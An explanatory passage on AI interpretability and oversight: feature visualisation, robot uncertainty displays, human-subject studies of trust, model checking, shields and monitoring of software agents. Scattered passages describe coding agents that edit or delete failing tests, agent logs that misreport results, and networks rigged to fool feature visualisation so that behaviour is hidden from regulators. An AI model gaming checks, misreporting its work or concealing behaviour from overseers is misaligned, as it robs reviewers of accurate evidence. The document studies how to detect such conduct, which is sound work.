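In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks for which these pictures are meaningless. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced during feature visualisation. An altered unit that responded to feathers in photographs still does, but during feature visualisation it responds to something else, so the picture might show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With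 another technique, they made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

A company could in principle use such a trick to hide a network's behaviour from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary, unaltered network. If a picture generated for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate the network much as photographs of cats do. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from the generated picture resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated things did, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

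They also proved a limit on what these pictures can guarantee. Suppose a unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, and feature visualisation finds the exact images that produce 0 and 1. Many different units could give those outputs for the same two images but different outputs for every other image. For any other image, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is therefore 0.5, which could be wrong by 0.5, and someone could make the same prediction without the pictures. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler functions. Because it concerns the worst case, it doesn't show that the pictures are usually wrong for networks people train in practice.

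*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations inside the network are distributed like those of real photographs, such as pictures of the relevant class, rather than searching for the image that produces the greatest output. It also gives more weight to activations that matter to the unit being visualised. If a neuron detects a bird's beak, for example, this should keep out the grass that often appears in the same photographs. The resulting pictures are easier to recognise, and the evaluation included a study with people.

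Easier recognition doesn't prove that a picture is faithful. VITAL is designed to match the activations of real photographs, so a good result on the similarity test by Geirhos and colleagues would partly reflect that design. Its pictures also depend on which photographs the researchers choose as references. A stronger test would be to have people who have seen the picture predict how the unit responds to new photographs.

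### Showing plans and uncertainty

For an operator supervising the delivery robot, a map of its planned path is much more useful than a picture of a neuron, because the operator can notice that the path crosses a building site and stop the robot before it gets there. Driverless cars can show passengers a similar map, along with the vehicles and pedestrians the software has detected. Robots can also project their path onto the floor for people nearby.

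Israelsen describes an operator who can switch a robot vehicle between "aggressive" and "conservative" decision-making. Drawing the path for each setting, with its estimated chance of success, would show the operator how the settings differ. Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish assurances that are the same for everyone from those that adapt to a user's experience. For example, a new operator might see the reason for every stop, while an experienced one sees reasons only for unusual stops.

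Displays often show uncertainty about a robot's position as an ellipse around the robot, and they should label what the ellipse's size represents. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an ellipse drawn at one standard deviation contains the true position only 39 per cent of the time, because the familiar figure of 68 per cent applies to a single dimension. At two standard deviations the figure is 86 per cent, so an operator who assumed 95 per cent would underestimate the risk of a wheel going over the kerb.

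Averages can also produce absurd pictures. If the robot may pass a parked van on the left or on the right, the average of the two paths goes through the van. Drawing several possible paths, with the likelier ones darker, avoids this.

Engineers can check these displays against what happens next. If the displayed band should contain the robot's position five seconds later 95 per cent of the time but does so only 80 per cent of the time, it is too narrow. Engineers should also find out where the displayed path comes from. In a robot that plans a path and then follows it, the display shows the plan itself. A network that converts camera images directly into steering may have no such plan, and its developers may train an extra output to draw a predicted path, which the robot may not follow.

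### Inspecting the records of software agents

A software agent's record can contain thousands of messages, commands, results and file changes. A viewing tool can group these in a collapsible outline, put them on a timeline and show each file before and after a change. If the agent reports that all tests passed, a reviewer can go straight to the last test run to check, and can see whether the agent edited the tests beforehand. The agent's written reasoning may help the reviewer decide where to look, but the commands and their results are better evidence of what it did.

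The larger problem is choosing which records to read. If an agent deletes files it should have kept in one run out of 200, a reviewer who reads 50 random runs has a 22 per cent chance of seeing it. Some reviewers therefore ask a language model to search all the records and flag suspicious ones. Reading the flagged runs shows how many flags are correct but not how many cases the search missed, so someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged runs. A viewer may also plot thousands of runs with t-SNE or UMAP to show groups of similar behaviour, but those groups can mislead in all the ways already described.

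### From a picture to a confirmed finding

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a conclusion, and Atrey and colleagues say much the same about saliency maps. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) also advises people to run experiments to validate what they learn from UMAP.

Atrey and colleagues suggest turning a saliency map into a claim with three parts: the objects that the map marks, what the agent has learned about them, and the behaviour that results. Suppose a map for the delivery robot highlights the shadow of a lamp-post. The claim might be that the robot has learned to treat this shadow as a sign of a safe junction, and so crosses when it sees one. Any of the three parts could be wrong, and an experiment can test them.

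The engineer might take 200 simulated scenes that played no part in suggesting the claim, remove the lamp-post's shadow from each and count how often the robot's decision changes. As a control, the engineer would separately remove a shadow of similar size that the map left dark. If the decision changes in 60 scenes without the lamp-post's shadow and in 5 without the other, the robot depends on the lamp-post's shadow in scenes like these. If the counts are 6 and 5, there is little reason to believe the claim.

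The change must also affect only the shadow. Moving the simulated sun would remove the shadow but could also put glare on the traffic light, and the robot might be reacting to the glare instead. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, because it disturbs something else that matters. If a cleaner experiment gives the same result, the engineer can retrain the robot on scenes with more varied shadows and repeat the experiment. A new saliency map with no bright patch on the shadow wouldn't be enough to show that the fault had gone.

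## Experiments on whether these methods help people judge a system

Forecasts, readable rules and pictures of a system's workings help an operator only if they lead to better decisions. Researchers test this with controlled experiments, in which people see different information about the same system. If the researchers assign people to groups at random, any reliable difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the information.

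### What the experiments measure

Most of these experiments measure at least one of four things: reported trust, reliance, error detection and team results. Researchers measure error detection by including cases in which the system is wrong and counting how many people notice. Team results measure how well the person and the system perform together.

Operators can detect more errors while the team's overall results get worse. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 crossing decisions, 10 of them wrong. Without a new display, operators stop 4 of the wrong crossings and 2 of the right ones. With it, they stop 6 of the wrong ones and 12 of the right ones. They now catch 60 per cent of the wrong crossings instead of 40 per cent, but they make 16 mistakes instead of 8. The display is worth having only if a missed wrong crossing is more than five times as harmful as a needless stop.

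### A robot that reports its own chances

Conlon and colleagues tested whether the outcome-assessment score, which software computes from simulated trips, helps people supervise a robot. They recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could switch at any time between driving the robot themselves and letting it drive itself, or they could abort the task. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself.

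Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each step of manual driving. Ignoring the deduction for manual driving, aborting gave a higher expected score only if the chance of failure was above 60 per cent.

In one group of tasks, a sentence above the map reported the robot's confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". In another group, the same participants saw no report. The experiment randomly assigned each participant either informed reports, which were based on the score, or random ones. It also randomly assigned whether the robot drove well or moved at random half the time.

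Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, and call the effect moderate. But their test statistic, 19.8 from 904 tasks, implies a V of only about 0.15. The test also assumes that all tasks are independent, although each person did several, so the result is less certain than it appears.

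Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the fall in failures may come from trips they gave up rather than completed. Aborting can still be a good decision, since giving up a delivery is better than losing the robot.

Reported trust rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly (*p* = 0.06 for ratings of the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Better driving by the robot had a much larger effect, raising both ratings by about one standard deviation.

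Participants took more control when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good". Conlon and colleagues measured control by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so a trip with 30 robot moves and 10 participant moves scores 0.5. As in the experiment with coloured squares, a trust questionnaire alone would have missed most of the reports' effect.

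### Why the random reports matter

Random reports test whether the accuracy of informed reports matters. Comparing informed reports with no reports can't show this, because any message about the robot's chances might make people more careful. Random reports read "good" or "very good" 40 per cent of the time, however many craters lie ahead. If they reduced failures as much as informed reports did, the score would be no more useful than a reminder to pay attention.

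Conlon and colleagues plotted the results for random reports but left them out of their tests on failures and trust, so the study doesn't settle how random reports affect either. They did include random reports when they analysed who drove, and saw that operators tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. An operator who sees an incorrect report of "very good" may therefore let the robot drive into a crater.

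Even the informed reports may have been too optimistic about the robot that drove badly because, according to the paper, the software simulated the robot's planned policy without its random moves. Israelsen and colleagues, who developed the score, write that there is evidence of clear benefits from it. This experiment supports the claim that showing people a report helps them, but it is weaker evidence that the report has to be accurate to help.

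### Tables, trees and rules

The same readable model can be easier or harder to use depending on its form. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several variables. Participants used each form to solve problems, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and participants also voted them the easiest to use.

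This is a little surprising, since researchers who want readable policies mostly build trees. A table could also make some faults easier to see. The delivery robot's tree sends it across a red light after 90 seconds without checking for cars. A full table would need a row that reads "red light, waited more than 90 seconds, car close: cross", which an engineer would find hard to overlook. But the experiment measured how well people could use a model, so it doesn't show whether tables help them notice that a model is wrong.

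### Readable models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested that difference in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some saw these weights (the "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (the "black box"). The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always predicted the same price.

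The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model. The other participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The strangest had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced this apartment because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features followed theirs, although the researchers had expected them to. Both groups would have done better by copying the model. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't (*p* = 0.003). For a less unusual apartment, with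 one bedroom and two bathrooms, the result depended on the measure.

The later experiments tested possible explanations:

- In the second, 750 people saw prices cut to a tenth, close to typical American ones. The results were much the same, so unfamiliar New York prices were not the cause.
- In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those with the clear model were then no worse at correcting its mistakes, but they were no better either.
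- In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again did worse. With it, there was no significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. They also suspected anchoring, because participants in the first two experiments could see their own guess at the model's prediction when they estimated the price. People with the clear model had guessed its prediction accurately, and that prediction was too high. But the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

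An operator reading the delivery robot's rule might similarly fail to notice a cyclist. The experiments suggest two remedies: flagging unusual situations, and asking people to make their own judgement before they see the machine's. The second is hard to use at a junction, where the operator has only a few seconds, but it could work when the operator approves a route at the depot.

### Displays in automated cars

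Experiments on displays in automated cars often measure how passengers feel. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) showed 74 people simulated drives over three days. Most saw graphics over the road that could mark detected objects, the likely paths of other road users and the car's own planned path. Some participants rated a design made by averaging the choices of eight experts. Others made their own design, or rated a series of designs while software used their ratings to improve each new one.

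Designs that the software developed from random starting points received higher ratings for trust, predictability and perceived safety than the experts' design. Participants whose designs kept adapting on the second and third days gave them an average usefulness rating of 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 from participants whose designs stayed fixed.

This result counts against the idea that experts can design one display for everyone, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the average of eight designs may be one that none of the experts would have chosen. Second, the software was optimised for the same ratings that the researchers used to judge it. Nobody had to take over the car or spot a mistake, so an attractive display that hid the car's errors could have scored just as well.

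Experiments are more useful when they measure behaviour as well as trust. Colley and colleagues describe two earlier studies of displays that show how uncertain a car is. Beller and colleagues used a simple symbol with human features, which increased both trust and awareness of the situation. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars, and their participants trusted the automation less but took control sooner. If the car really is unreliable when it shows high uncertainty, the bars worked well, but a designer who looked only at trust would have rejected them.

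More information doesn't always help passengers either. In another study that Colley and colleagues cite, showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort.

### Reviewing the work of software agents

A software agent can show its user a plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people judge the agent. The researchers gave 248 people an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. It attempted six everyday jobs, such as paying a credit card bill, and its plans for three of them had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could only watch.

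This involvement didn't help people judge when to trust the agent, although he and his colleagues had expected it to. In one task, the agent had to make two currency transactions. Its plan put both into a single step, so it carried out only one and failed every time unless someone edited the plan. Two groups couldn't edit the plan, and only 11 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other doubted it.

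He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which made people's judgement look worse than it was on another task, paying a credit card bill. The plan for that task was flawed, but the agent still paid the bill correctly in 78 per cent of unsupervised attempts, so people who expected the plan to work were usually right.

Involving people had mixed effects on the results. Editing plans raised the success rate on the currency job from zero to 10–13 per cent, but it made all three correct plans worse on average. Checking each action helped most on a travel booking, where the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. The success rate there rose from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent.

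An agent can also show its steps after it has finished a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could read the agent's steps and look at screenshots, but they still ended up with a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two.

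The second study compared three ways to summarise a run. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

In the third study, a new interface set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the old interface, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider too little to matter. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their wrong answer. The study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge an interface by how confident its users feel.

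Coding agents pose a similar problem, because faulty code can pass its automatic tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

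*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for VibeTrace, a tool that turns a coding agent's record into a visual summary. Twenty people with experience of coding agents looked at ten real records and answered multiple-choice questions such as where an error was or what caused it. They got more answers right and worked faster with the summaries than with the agent's ordinary text display.

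The two coding experiments may disagree because they set different tasks. Participants who were asked where an error was knew that there was one, whereas those supervising the agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had to suspect a problem without being prompted. A good visualisation may help people find a fault when they are looking for one but not make them more likely to look.

### What short online experiments leave out

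Recruiting hundreds of people for an online experiment is cheap, but these experiments often replace the real task with a much simpler one. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 206 people looked at computer-generated pictures of driving scenes, such as another car cutting in on a busy highway, and chose a response from a list. Choosing "take over" from a list shows what people think they would do, but not whether a driver who has been reading for half an hour could do it in time.

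Researchers running short experiments can also mistake people's first reactions for lasting effects. In the study by Colley and colleagues, participants whose displays kept adapting rated their mental effort at 7.3 on the first day, 4.9 on the second and 4.4 on the third, on a scale from 1 to 20. Most of the drop came between the first two days, so a one-day study would have mostly measured people getting used to the display.

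People may pay less attention to a system's work the longer they use it. One of 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday use of AI said they checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while. This change has little time to happen in an hour-long experiment.

Errors are also much more common in experiments than in a good product. Half the plans in the study by He and colleagues had flaws. If the delivery robot makes a dangerous decision once in 2,000 crossings and an operator watches 100 crossings a day, the operator will see about one dangerous decision every 20 working days. People who catch half the errors in a laboratory may catch far fewer when errors are that rare.

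### Would experts do better?

Defenders of these methods can reply that the experiments mostly test the wrong people, because engineers have weeks rather than seconds to study a model and know what it ought to do. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and used this to design the apartments that misled their participants. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The doctors who recognised the asthma rule as dangerous also had time and knowledge.

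Some evidence from real scientific work suggests that expertise helps. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) analysed errors in three experiments that a human and a team of AI agents ran together. The human caught errors that others had made, and these catches accounted for 18, 8 and 18 per cent of all corrections in the three experiments. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human could check whether a result made physical sense. These figures cover only the errors that someone caught, and there was no comparison group, so they don't show how much worse the agents would have done alone.

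Experience with AI is not enough to make people good at judging a system. The participants in the first browser study all worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents, but they still missed errors. He and colleagues also found that people who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded (a correlation of −0.2). Knowledge of the subject may matter more than experience with the tool, but none of these experiments compared them directly.

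A direct test would randomly assign displays to professional operators and follow them for months, but such a trial is difficult because errors are rare. If the system made one dangerous decision in every 2,000 crossings, 20 operators who each watched 100 crossings a day would see about 50 such decisions in 50 working days. If half the operators used a new display and caught 20 of their 25, while the others caught 15 of theirs, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers could add artificial errors to get a clearer answer, but operators who saw errors more often would probably watch more closely.

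## Model checking of plans and decisions

People who supervise a system can only catch errors that occur while they are watching, and in experiments they miss many of these. Model checking software searches every behaviour of the model, however rare, so finding an error doesn't depend on someone noticing it while the system runs.

### How the search works

Suppose engineers want to show that the delivery robot and a car are never in a junction together.

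1. They describe the system as states and transitions. The robot can be waiting, ready to cross, crossing, or past the junction. The car can be away, approaching, or in the junction. This makes 12 combined states. At each step, either the robot or the car moves. The robot becomes ready only when the car is away, and a car never enters while the robot is crossing.
2. They write down the property: the robot is never crossing while the car is in the junction.
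3. The model checker starts with the robot waiting and the car away. It lists every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones.
4. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it returns the path to that state as a counterexample. Otherwise, it has proved the property for this model.

The model checker returns a counterexample with four steps. The robot sees a clear road and gets ready, a car approaches, the car enters the junction, and the robot enters too because it doesn't look again. A test trip would reveal this fault only if a car arrived in the short gap between looking and moving.

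If the robot looked and moved in a single step, the "ready" states would disappear. The checker would then reach eight of the nine remaining states, all except the collision. Real robots take time to move, so a more detailed model would have to include that delay.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Many requirements concern the order of events. Engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

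| In words | In symbols | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always *P* | □*P* | *P* is true now and at every later step | □ not (robot crossing and car in junction) |
| Eventually *P* | ◇*P* | *P* is true now or at some later step | ◇ parcel delivered |
| *P* until *Q* | *P* U *Q* | *Q* is true now or later, and *P* is true at every step before that | robot waiting U road clear |

*What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains how to combine "always" and "eventually" in TLA+, a language for specifying software designs. □◇*P* means that *P* keeps happening, as when a robot returns to its charger again and again. ◇□*P* means that *P* becomes true at some point and stays true, as when a robot parks for good. □(*P* → ◇*Q*) means that whenever *P* happens, *Q* happens then or later, as when every call to the operator eventually gets an answer.

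A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite path is enough to violate it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and in a finite model the counterexample is usually a path that ends in an endless loop. The junction model violates the liveness property "the robot eventually gets past", because cars could keep arriving forever before the robot takes its turn. Engineers could assume that traffic leaves gaps and that the robot uses them, or let the robot call the operator after a long wait.

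SPIN, a model checker for software with several processes running at once, checks such formulas by looking for violations. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains that SPIN turns the negation of the property into a small automaton that accepts only behaviours that violate the property. SPIN then runs this automaton in step with the model. Any behaviour that both allow is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds.

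Some requirements don't fit this kind of logic. Wayne points out that a TLA+ property must be true of each behaviour separately, so it can't directly express that a game is winnable, which requires only one winning behaviour, or that 95 per cent of responses arrive within five milliseconds, which depends on many behaviours together. Other temporal logics have operators for "some behaviour" or for probabilities. None of them helps if nobody can define a term the requirement depends on. A formula can include "cyclist ahead" as a fact about the state, but it can't easily define which camera images show a cyclist.

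### Why the number of states explodes

Each new part of a model multiplies the number of states. The junction with one robot and one car had 12 combined states, so ten separate junctions like it have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a single robot already give more than a billion combinations. Ed Clarke, a co-inventor of model checking, called his work on this problem, known as state explosion, a "27-year quest" in the title of a symposium talk (NASA, 2009).

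There are several remedies:

- Abstraction removes details that don't matter to the property. The colour of the parcel can go, and an exact battery reading might become "enough to get home" or "not enough".
- Partial-order reduction avoids checking the same events in every possible order. If ten robots at ten separate junctions each take one step, there are more than 3.6 million orders, but they all lead to the same state.
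- Symbolic model checking represents a whole set of states by one formula. "The car is away" covers every state with no car nearby, whatever the battery level.
- Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a certain length, such as 50 steps. It is good at finding faults, but finding none doesn't rule out a longer counterexample.

Abstraction can also make the result wrong. If the simplified model leaves out something the real system can do, the checker may miss a fault. If it adds behaviours the real system lacks, a proof still applies to the real system, but a counterexample may be a false alarm. Engineers who want a proof therefore try to add behaviours rather than lose them. Havelund and colleagues built a tool that abstracts Java programs in this way. In one program, a counter could grow without limit, but all that mattered was how it compared with another counter. The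 tool replaced the numbers with true-or-false facts such as "the two counters are equal", which made the number of states finite.

### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was an autonomous controller that ran the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for a short experiment in May 1999. One part planned tasks, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans. Two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues used the SPIN model checker to check some of the Executive's core functions.

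Tasks on the spacecraft could lock a condition they needed, such as a camera being on, to stop other tasks from changing it. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. They checked whether every task released all its locks before it ended, and whether every task that relied on a locked condition eventually stopped if that condition failed. The second property has the form □(*P* → ◇*Q*).

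Model checking revealed five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and one made code run twice unnecessarily. Each search took 20 seconds or less, but building the model took about 12 person-weeks.

One of the errors was in a monitoring program that slept until something changed. Before sleeping, it checked whether anything had changed while it was busy. If a change arrived after this check but before the program fell asleep, it missed the signal and slept anyway. The delivery robot's fault at the junction has the same form, since the robot also acts on an out-of-date check. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

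The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999, and by the next morning the Executive had stopped. Two of its processes were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same kind of gap between checking and sleeping, in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the fault, because it occurred only with very unlucky timing. The flight team found the cause that day, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday. The team also wrote a repair, but the mission decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the fault was unlikely to recur.

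Havelund's group then tried to find the fault over a weekend without help from the flight team. Some members picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code. Others, who didn't know which fault their colleagues suspected, wrote a simplified version in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated this version for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

The case is strong evidence that model checking can find timing faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that a fuller check would have prevented the deadlock. The group knew that communication between two processes had failed, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997 when they read the code. The faulty code did not exist at the time of the first check. Every error in the 1997 model was also in the real code, but nobody had shown that the model preserved all the code's errors, so a clean result would not have proved the code correct.

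### Checking the program that makes the choices

Later versions of Java PathFinder search a program directly, which avoids much of the work of building a model by hand. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues extended this approach to rational agents, programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. In their designs, a rational agent makes the high-level choices while other software handles vision and movement.

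For the delivery robot, an engineer might check this property:

□(the robot believes a car is near → it does not intend to cross)

The checker tries every combination of beliefs that the sensors could supply. Ten yes-or-no beliefs give 1,024 combinations each time the beliefs can change. That is few enough to check, but there are too many possible camera images to check every one.

The proof covers what the robot chooses given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If the vision system misses a cyclist, the robot may follow its rules and still hit the cyclist. Separating beliefs from choices does make faults easier to trace, because after a collision investigators can check the recorded beliefs to see whether the robot misjudged the scene or made a bad choice.

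*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues organised, describes a trade-off between explicit rules, which are often easier to verify, and machine learning, which usually handles large problems better. One of its examples is Care-O-bot, a robot assistant in a house full of sensors at the University of Hertfordshire. Groups of high-level rules control its behaviour, and users can add new ones. Researchers model-checked its decision-making and provided a way to verify behaviours that users had added. Checking these additions matters because a new rule can conflict with an old one even if each is sensible by itself.

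### How likely is the robot to arrive?

A robot that gets stuck even once in a million trips will fail the property "always eventually arrives". Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a behaviour is.

Suppose that on each attempt at a junction, the delivery robot passes with probability 0.90, has to retry with probability 0.08, and gets stuck for good with probability 0.02. Let *p* be the probability that it eventually passes. It can pass on this attempt, or it can retry and be back where it started:

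*p* = 0.90 + 0.08*p*, so *p* = 0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978.

The probability of passing all three junctions is *p*³, or about 0.936. A model checker calculates such probabilities for larger models by writing one equation for each state and solving the equations together.

Engineers can also set a requirement, such as P≥0.9(◇ parcel delivered), which means that the robot must deliver the parcel with probability at least 0.9. This robot meets the requirement, and still does if it is allowed only four attempts in total, because the probability of passing all three junctions with at most one retry is about 0.904.

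If the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.04 and the probability of retrying falls to 0.06, *p* becomes 0.90 / 0.94. The probability of passing all three junctions falls to about 0.878, and the robot no longer meets the requirement. Its chance of failing has nearly doubled, from 6.4 to 12.2 per cent, even though its chance of passing a junction on any one attempt hasn't changed.

When the robot has a choice, the model is a Markov decision process, and the checker finds the highest or lowest probability of an outcome under any policy. Suppose the robot can ask an operator to steer it through a junction, which works 97 per cent of the time. With the original figures, the robot does better alone, succeeding 97.8 per cent of the time, but with the changed figures it does better by asking, which raises its best chance of delivering the parcel from 0.878 to about 0.913. Whatever the robot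 chooses, its chance of delivering the parcel is at least the lowest probability the checker finds.

The outcome-assessment score described earlier relies on simulated trips, which can easily miss rare disasters. A model checker covers every path in the model, including the rare ones. But its result depends on the accuracy of the assumed probabilities, which engineers have to compare with the robot's records.

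Engineers often need both kinds of checking. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. It must visit four places in order, slow down if radiation passes one threshold, and stop and wait for recovery if it passes a higher one. One model checker establishes that the controller follows its rules, and another, PRISM, calculates the risks to the mission.

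### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield uses the results of model checking while the robot is working. It has a set of allowed actions for each state. The robot carries out the action its policy picks if that action is in the set; otherwise the shield replaces it with an allowed action, such as the one the policy rates highest. The policy can be a neural network that people cannot interpret. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shields this way, so that they change an action only when necessary.

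*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds shields for small simulated worlds. It generates a model of the world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. In one world, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shield kept the agent at different distances from the lava.

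The risk of an action should include what could happen afterwards. Driving into a junction may be harmless for the first second but leave the robot with no way to avoid a car. A shield that considered only the next second would intervene too late, when every remaining action was dangerous.

The choice of threshold also needs to account for the robot's whole working life, because a small limit on the risk of each action doesn't guarantee a small risk overall. In the earlier example, the delivery robot's best policy was to cross at once, with a collision probability of 0.0005. A threshold of 0.0001 would block that crossing, but a threshold of 0.001 would allow it every time. Over 1,000 such crossings, the probability of at least one collision would be about 39 per cent.

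Shields can also protect a robot during training, when it tries many bad actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) with this idea and advises training on the action that the robot carried out. Otherwise, if the shield replaced "cross" with "wait" and nothing bad happened, the robot could learn that crossing in front of cars is safe.

How well a shield works depends on how accurate its model is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* deals with missing knowledge by learning the model from data and updating the shield as more data arrive. This approach has to balance safety against exploration, because a robot that avoids all unfamiliar actions will not collect the data to show that some of them are safe.

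### Checking software agents

A software agent built on a language model has no readable decision program to check, and it can receive any text as input. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) considers it impractical to prove such a model correct before release, and recommends monitoring its behaviour against formal rules. Monitoring covers only the current run, so it can't establish that every possible run is safe.

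Ferrando also describes Pro2Guard, which represents an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities but no choices. A probabilistic model checker can then estimate the chance of an unsafe outcome before it happens. Suppose that when a coding agent's tests fail, it fixes the code 70 per cent of the time, fails to fix it and tries again 25 per cent of the time, and deletes the failing test 5 per cent of the time. The chance that it eventually deletes the test is 0.05 / (0.70 + 0.05), or about 7 per cent. If that chance is too high, the monitor can ask for human approval as soon as a test fails.

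The main weakness is the assumption that the next step depends only on the current state. An agent that has failed five times may be much more likely to delete a test than one that has failed once. Engineers could add the number of failures to the state, but they would then have fewer records for estimating each probability. They would also have to re-estimate the probabilities after each update to the language model.

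### Proofs have become cheaper

Model checking usually needs a finite model, which it searches automatically. Theorem proving derives a property from definitions and axioms by logical steps, so it can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a proof by induction could show that a traffic rule works for any number of robots, while an ordinary model checker would have to check two robots, then three, and so on. But someone has to find the proof. Proof assistants are programs that help people write proofs and that check every step. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) note in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* that such proofs can rule out a whole class of bugs in a program.

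This used to take too much expert work for most software. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an article by Galois, a company that specialises in such methods, reported that an early version of the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to guide it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification much cheaper. He argued that a language model's mistakes in writing proofs do little harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

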